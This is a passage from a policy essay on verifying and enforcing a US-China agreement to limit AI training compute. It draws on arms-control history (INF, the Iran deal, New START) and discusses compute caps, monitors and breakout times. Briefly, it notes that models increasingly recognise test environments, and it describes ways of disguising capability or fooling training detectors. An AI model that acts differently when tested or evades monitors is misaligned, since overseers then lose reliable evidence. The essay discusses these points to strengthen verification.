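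AI monitoring could let a government make an accusation without revealing an intelligence source, if both governments receive the same signed readings from sensors they designed together. But this applies only to declared sites. Evidence of a secret data centre would probably come from satellites or spies, and the arguments over revealing sources would return.

### The INF Treaty: eleven years from detection to collapse

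In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. Their inspections outside each other's missile factories ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

US intelligence believes Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explains how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty allowed flights beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 well beyond that distance from a fixed launcher, then at shorter ranges from a mobile one. Either set of tests could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a banned weapon. An AI agreement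 that judged each training run separately could have a similar loophole, so inspectors should consider related runs together.

American officials had identified suspicious activity by 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). They raised it with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in 2014. The treaty's joint commission did not meet to discuss the issue until November 2016, and made no progress. By the end of that year, Russia had reportedly begun deploying the missile.

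Russia denied the violation throughout. It demanded information that could reveal how the United States had discovered the missile, and accused the United States of violations too. It acknowledged the 9M729's existence only after the United States published the missile's Russian name. In January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it couldn't fly a banned distance, if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania couldn't fire banned missiles. The United States instead insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Russia then showed foreign officers a missile canister, which couldn't prove how far the missile could fly. The two governments might have made more progress if they had agreed years earlier on a test to settle such a dispute.

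The United States declared Russia in "material breach" of the INF Treaty in December 2018 and gave it 60 days to comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. President Trump had also complained that China, which never signed the treaty, could build the missiles it banned.

Withdrawal was the restorative response Iklé had distrusted. It freed the United States to build similar missiles, but US intelligence thought Russia probably wanted to escape the limit anyway, and ending a treaty hardly penalizes a violator that wants to be free of it.

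An earlier dispute ended better. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where another treaty prohibited one. The United States eventually refused to conclude new agreements on strategic weapons while the radar remained, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and promised to dismantle it. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* includes this among its four historical cases of non-compliance. No guarantor forced the Soviet Union to comply, but by then its leaders wanted new agreements, which the United States could withhold.

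### The Iran nuclear deal: compliance was not enough

In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for relief from sanctions. The deal set deadlines for resolving disputes over access to suspicious sites. Iran and the inspectors had 14 days to reach an agreement. If they failed, a joint commission had seven days to decide, and Iran had three more to carry out the decision. The decision needed the votes of only five of the commission's eight members, so Iran, Russia and China couldn't block access together.

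The 24 days were reasonable for uranium because its traces are hard to remove. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 2 × 10^26 operations, and the operator could copy the resulting model elsewhere. An AI agreement could also use deadlines and a majority vote, but would need a much faster procedure.

The deal began to fail in 2018, when the United States left even though inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. The Trump administration objected that the limits on Iran's nuclear programme were too weak, and that the deal did not cover Iran's ballistic missiles or its part in regional conflicts. Iran continued to comply at first, then gradually exceeded the limits as American sanctions intensified. European governments wanted to save the deal but couldn't persuade large companies to keep trading with Iran and risk losing access to the American market.

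Better monitoring would not have solved this problem, because accurate reports of compliance can reduce fears of cheating but don't address the objection that the rules are too weak. The deal also gave Iran little protection if a powerful partner left, apart from the right to stop complying itself.

### Who could guarantee an agreement between the United States and China?

Neither another country nor the UN Security Council has enough power over both Washington and Beijing to act as a guarantor.

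Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together do serious harm to the American or Chinese AI industry, because their companies make advanced chips, memory or the machines that produce them. But all four depend on the United States for their security, so China would have little reason to believe they would punish an American violation.

The two governments would therefore have to rely on substitutes. The simplest is reciprocal withdrawal, in which each side stops complying if the other stops. Neither needs permission to do this, but the threat works poorly against a country that wants to leave anyway, as the INF Treaty showed.

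Reciprocity can also damage monitoring before it affects the limits. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on nuclear weapons, but they had lost their best means of checking. An AI agreement could avoid this by allowing a limited response, such as letting the wronged country do as much extra training as the violator did, while keeping all the sensors on.

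### Automatic triggers

A second substitute is to start some responses automatically. In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed that continuous monitoring be the main form of verification and that unusual computing activity trigger a site inspection, so that no government would have to make an accusation. This would avoid the political reluctance that has kept challenge inspections from being used.

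The trigger for inspections would have to be selective. The 550 false alarms a year in the earlier example might be manageable, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities annually, but inspecting after every alarm from a monitor like Kimpson's would be impossible. A cheater might also cause harmless alarms to keep the inspectors busy, so the agreement should charge operators for repeated alarms they could have prevented.

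The Iran deal had an automatic penalty designed to avoid a veto. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic rule can remove the need for a vote, but governments still have to carry out the penalty, and few would willingly impose one on the United States or China.

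### Chips and peer pressure

Chip supply gives the United States and its partners more direct leverage. Scher and colleagues would control exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them, mainly to stop countries outside the agreement from building superintelligence. Between the two main parties, a cut-off would work slowly because it would not affect chips already installed, so a country planning a three-month breakout could ignore it.

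The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so threatening to restrict them would have little force. An agreement could create leverage by allowing more sales and making each delivery depend on compliance. That would give China more computing power, which many American officials would oppose. China has its own leverage through rare earths, metals that manufacturers need. Its restrictions on exporting them disrupted foreign industries in 2025.

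Financial regulation offers a model that relies less on the U.S. and Chinese governments punishing each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. They would choose early warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or an unusual increase in computing. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified work. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, and that the two countries should instead make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice.

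Wagman (2026), who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), wants AI negotiations to include people who have coordinated parties that don't trust each other. FATF sets standards against money laundering. Its members assess one another's controls, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks then examine transactions with those countries more carefully, which makes business there slower and more expensive. A similar body for AI could list countries with poor chip records, and cloud companies, insurers and lenders could treat data centres there as riskier.

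This would probably work better on smaller countries and private companies than on the two main parties. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not grant Ukraine's request to put Russia on its blacklist. Banks and cloud companies would find it even harder to avoid doing business with the United States or China.

### Sabotage and force

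Scher and colleagues would begin enforcement with diplomacy and sanctions but allow countries to escalate to other means of disrupting a project to build superintelligence. Sabotage is one of the less violent means. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It delayed uranium enrichment but did not stop it. Sabotage also works poorly as a public penalty because it is meant to look like an accident. A government whose data centre failed for ordinary reasons might suspect its rival and retaliate.

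Force can also make later monitoring harder. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium they had been tracking. A finished AI model would be even easier to move, since the violator could copy it to many places before an attack.

An attack on a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power. Even if 97 per cent of confirmed alarms were real, about one in 33 attacks made in response would hit a country that had complied. The threat of attack might deter a few violations, but a government would be reluctant to carry it out, and its rival would know that.

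Milder responses need more time to work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips could let a country openly break the agreement and build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft leaves the chips in place so people can keep using today's AI, and relies on strong verification and the political will to act quickly.

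## Keeping the agreement in force as AI advances

An agreement can stop working even if nobody breaks it. Developers learn to build the same model with less compute, so a fixed compute limit permits more capable models each year. Detectors designed for old chips can misread new ones. Companies in other countries catch up, and the leaders who signed the agreement leave office. An AI agreement might need its first revision within months, whereas nuclear treaties could go for years without new limits because missiles change slowly.

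### How a compute limit loosens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. With a fixed cap of C, a developer *t* years after signing could therefore train a model that would have taken

C × 3^t

The cap's effective level, measured in FLOP on the day of signing, doubles every 7.6 months at the historical rate of progress. The table applies this rate to the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP. It also shows what would happen if restrictions on research halved the pace of progress, or if AI researchers doubled it.

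| Effective level doubles every | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| 7.6 months (historical rate) | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 3.8 months | 9 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^26 |

To keep the original standard, inspectors would also have to look for smaller clusters. The draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues point out that at this rate consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't want governments to monitor those.

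Progress also includes sudden jumps that the average doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factof about seven, which amounts to roughly two years of progress at once. Governments would have some warning that a limit was becoming less effective if progress were steady, but they might not with a jump like this.

The historical rate of progress may overstate how fast the field would advance under a compute cap, because many new methods help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by 10 per cent at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25. A low cap would keep developers from training at the scale where such a method helps most.

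### Is progress getting faster?

New evidence on the pace of progress comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers measure how well it predicts by its loss, also called log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69, and a perfect one would score zero.

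On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's scores on its website (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Two days later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the 13 models in the data, which OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token had been rising by 2 per cent a year and was now rising by 17 per cent.

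A compute cap would not necessarily loosen seven times as fast, because loss also falls when developers use more compute, which a cap would prevent. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and larger training runs within a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test sample was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute. That chart would help negotiators most, because it would show how much of the improvement a compute cap would have allowed.

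### Limiting results as well as compute

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Better methods wouldn't loosen such a limit, because it applies to the finished model rather than to the resources used to build it. A sealed inspection facility might also be able to check compliance by running the model on secret test text and reporting only whether it had crossed the limit.

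The main gap is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic's chief science officer supports shared measures for pacing AI, but warns that pretraining loss does not capture this stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, and a cap on loss alone would encourage developers to do more of it.

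The draft treaty's compute cap does count reinforcement learning, so requiring developers to stay under both limits could offset the weaknesses of each.

A developer could also make its model look less capable than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, which again raises the problem of protecting secrets. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a first standard that developers could amend as they learned how people got around it.

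### Shorter breakout times

Larsen and colleagues worry more about an overhang, meaning progress that developers have made but not yet used. Suppose researchers keep improving their methods at the historical rate during a two-year cap. A country that then broke the cap could get nine times as much from the same chips, so a training run that would have taken nine months at signing would take one. It would therefore become easier to gain from breaking the agreement as governments grew used to it.

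AI that does AI research could shorten breakout time further. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

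Doubling the speed of research could weaken deterrence considerably. Suppose a breakout takes six months, half for research and half for a training run that AI can't speed up. If research goes twice as fast, the breakout takes four and a half months. If a monitor has a 10 per cent chance of catching the breakout each month, its chance of catching it in time falls from 47 to 38 per cent. Deterrence in the earlier example required more than 40 per cent, so the same monitor would no longer be good enough.

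A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series on LessWrong, disputes METR's explanation. It points out that OpenAI's models had a similar acceleration in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to explain it. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, the acceleration could be a single step rather than the start of a feedback loop. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but is less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold it back.

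A verifier would struggle to settle this question from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Although METR saw this evidence, a rival government probably wouldn't, so an agreement should assume a shorter breakout time than the public data suggest.

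### Monitors that go out of date

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how quickly a training detector loses accuracy as chips and software change. The experiments described earlier suggest the loss could be fast. One of Kimpson's monitors flagged 29 per cent of a chip's ordinary work when the reference recordings came from a different day. Software like Meta's, which smooths power swings for legitimate reasons, could weaken the signal across a whole site overnight.

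The verifier therefore needs to retest its detectors before an operator installs a new type of chip or a major software update. It would repeat the tests with known and disguised training, then run permitted work to measure false alarms. If there are no false alarms in 3,000 chip-hours, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one per 1,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips could finish that test in three hours. But at a site with 100,000 chips, a rate that low could still mean almost 100 false alarms an hour, so a large site needs a much longer test with varied work.

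If the detector fails, engineers have to refit it, and both sides could exploit the process. An operator could slip hidden training into the new reference recordings, or time an update to blind the detector. A verifier could delay its rival's new chips by never approving a test. A reasonable rule would treat untested chips as undeclared, but give the verifier a fixed number of days to test them. Running the old and new detectors side by side for a few weeks would show whether the new one misses anything the old one detects.

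Tests for AI inspectors can become outdated too. A November 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes* examined 19 tests of models' alignment and 36 of their capabilities. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. An upgraded inspector might similarly recognise a planted violation that its predecessor had taken for a real one. Its score would then be weak evidence of how well it does its everyday work.

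### Newcomers and new governments

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Falling compute requirements make it more likely that others will catch up. At the historical rate of decline, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, which many more governments and companies could afford.

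The draft treaty would deny AI chips to countries that stay out and offer access to AI infrastructure, for permitted uses, to those that join. It would also let the United States and China add other powerful states to the executive council. Each addition would make the agreement harder to evade from outside, but it would also make the treaty harder to update, because the council amends it by consensus.

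Changes of government are less predictable. President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, which his predecessor had negotiated. His current term ends in January 2029, so an agreement signed in 2027 would face a new American president within two years. A treaty approved by the Senate is harder to abandon than a president's promise, though American presidents have withdrawn from such treaties too.

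### New START: good inspections and a fixed end date

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and several of these pressures helped end it. The treaty, in force from February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. Inspectors therefore visited bases at short notice, picked a missile and counted the objects on its front section, which the host could keep covered.

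The two countries also exchanged full inventories twice a year and notified each other when they moved, converted or destroyed a weapon. Inspectors knew what each base was supposed to hold, so any visit could expose a false entry. By February 2023, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. A register of AI chips with random inspections would work in much the same way.

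Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine prevented them from resuming. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, American officials reported that they could no longer confirm its compliance with the warhead limit, although they did not think it had gone far above the limit. An AI verifier left with only satellite images of data centres would be in the same position.

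The treaty's end date made matters worse. It lasted ten years and allowed extensions of no more than five years in total. The first Trump administration wanted a broader deal that included China, whose arsenal was growing outside any limit. The new Biden administration extended the treaty in February 2021, two days before it would have expired, and used the full five years, so the treaty allowed no further extension.

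President Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States did not take up the offer and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

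Negotiations on a replacement had not begun by late September, when a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That shared principle sets no numerical limits on any country's weapons.

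### Reviews and automatic changes

New START was set to expire unless the parties extended it. An AI agreement could last indefinitely, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would, but a fixed compute cap would still weaken as algorithms became more efficient. Their draft schedules a review conference every three years. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the cap's effective level would rise 27-fold between conferences. To keep it from more than doubling, the parties would have to lower the cap about every seven and a half months.

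The draft therefore lets its technical body change definitions and methods between conferences, unless the executive council vetoes the change. The technical body would test models trained within the limits to learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve, and would look for new ways of prompting old models that make them more capable. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly makes technical changes easier to adopt than amendments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, has never been amended and has adapted only through conferences every five years.

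A veto leaves the old cap in place, which favours whichever side wants looser limits. The parties could reverse this default by having the cap fall by a factor of three each year unless both agree to keep it higher. The Iran deal's sanctions clause reversed the default in a similar way. This would be crude, since progress might be slower than expected and honest developers would lose work that was still safe. It also couldn't continue for long, because within about four years a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^22, the level below which the draft doesn't even require approval.

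### Leaving without a head start

New START let either side withdraw on three months' notice, and the INF Treaty required six. Those periods were short, but building hundreds of missiles takes years. A country with its AI chips already installed could complete a three-month breakout before the other side had agreed on a response.

The notice period for withdrawal should be longer than the estimated breakout time, and the limits and sensors should stay in place until its last day. Both countries could then resume development on the same date, so leaving would give neither a head start. A government could ignore the notice period, but only by openly breaking the agreement.

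The draft treaty requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that year, to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment under supervision. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing this just when it had decided that the agreement endangered its vital interests. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips, or placing key infrastructure in third countries. A government that accepted these would give its rival a target in any unrelated crisis.

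A more modest safeguard would put the monitoring in a separate agreement that would stay in force if the limits ended. Russia set a small precedent when it suspended New START but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. If a compute cap collapsed but the power meters stayed on, each government could see how fast the other was advancing instead of assuming the worst. The departing side would have a reason to accept this, since it would also want to keep watching its rival.

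### Starting small

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues for "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and the two would exchange methods for testing dangerous capabilities. The exchanges would not require trust, because officials can often tell from a technical conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus, and few people expect the two countries to begin with inspectors in data centres.

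Two other proposals would give the talks more structure. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body to agree on definitions, share routine information, set procedures for reporting incidents and review incidents afterwards. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before the September talks, the Center for American Progress recommends an emergency line and a working group on slowing development. It also recommends that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" narrowly at first and widen the definition later. It does not think it is enough for AI companies to police themselves.

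Steps like these could lead to inspections. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that starts with joint declarations and limited reports of chips and research. The two governments would next exchange confidential lists of data centres every year and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them before the full treaty took effect. Each step would produce something the next one needs, such as a list of data centres for inspectors to check.

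One objection is that this process takes too long. If the three preparatory stages took a year each, the final treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would by then be enough to train models that needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the process began. There would also be more chips in more places, and developers might already have trained a model that was dangerous to run, so limiting training would no longer be enough. Sheehan acknowledges that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient" and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

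Weak early steps could also create false confidence. If an incident line was quiet, it might be because nothing had happened or because nobody had reported it, and leaders who could point to a working dialogue might feel less pressure to negotiate limits. The channel could fail when leaders needed it. Godek and Elmgren model their dialogue on US-China military talks about safety at sea, which they see as evidence that narrow, regular meetings can last. China cancelled those talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

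These objections apply most strongly to steps that produce only meetings. Advance notice of large training runs would be nearly as easy to agree on as an incident line, and each government could compare the notices with what its satellites and intelligence agencies observed to learn whether the other side's declarations were accurate before its security depended on them. The two governments could also set a date for each stage when they agreed to the first, so that a missed date would be an early sign that the process had stalled.
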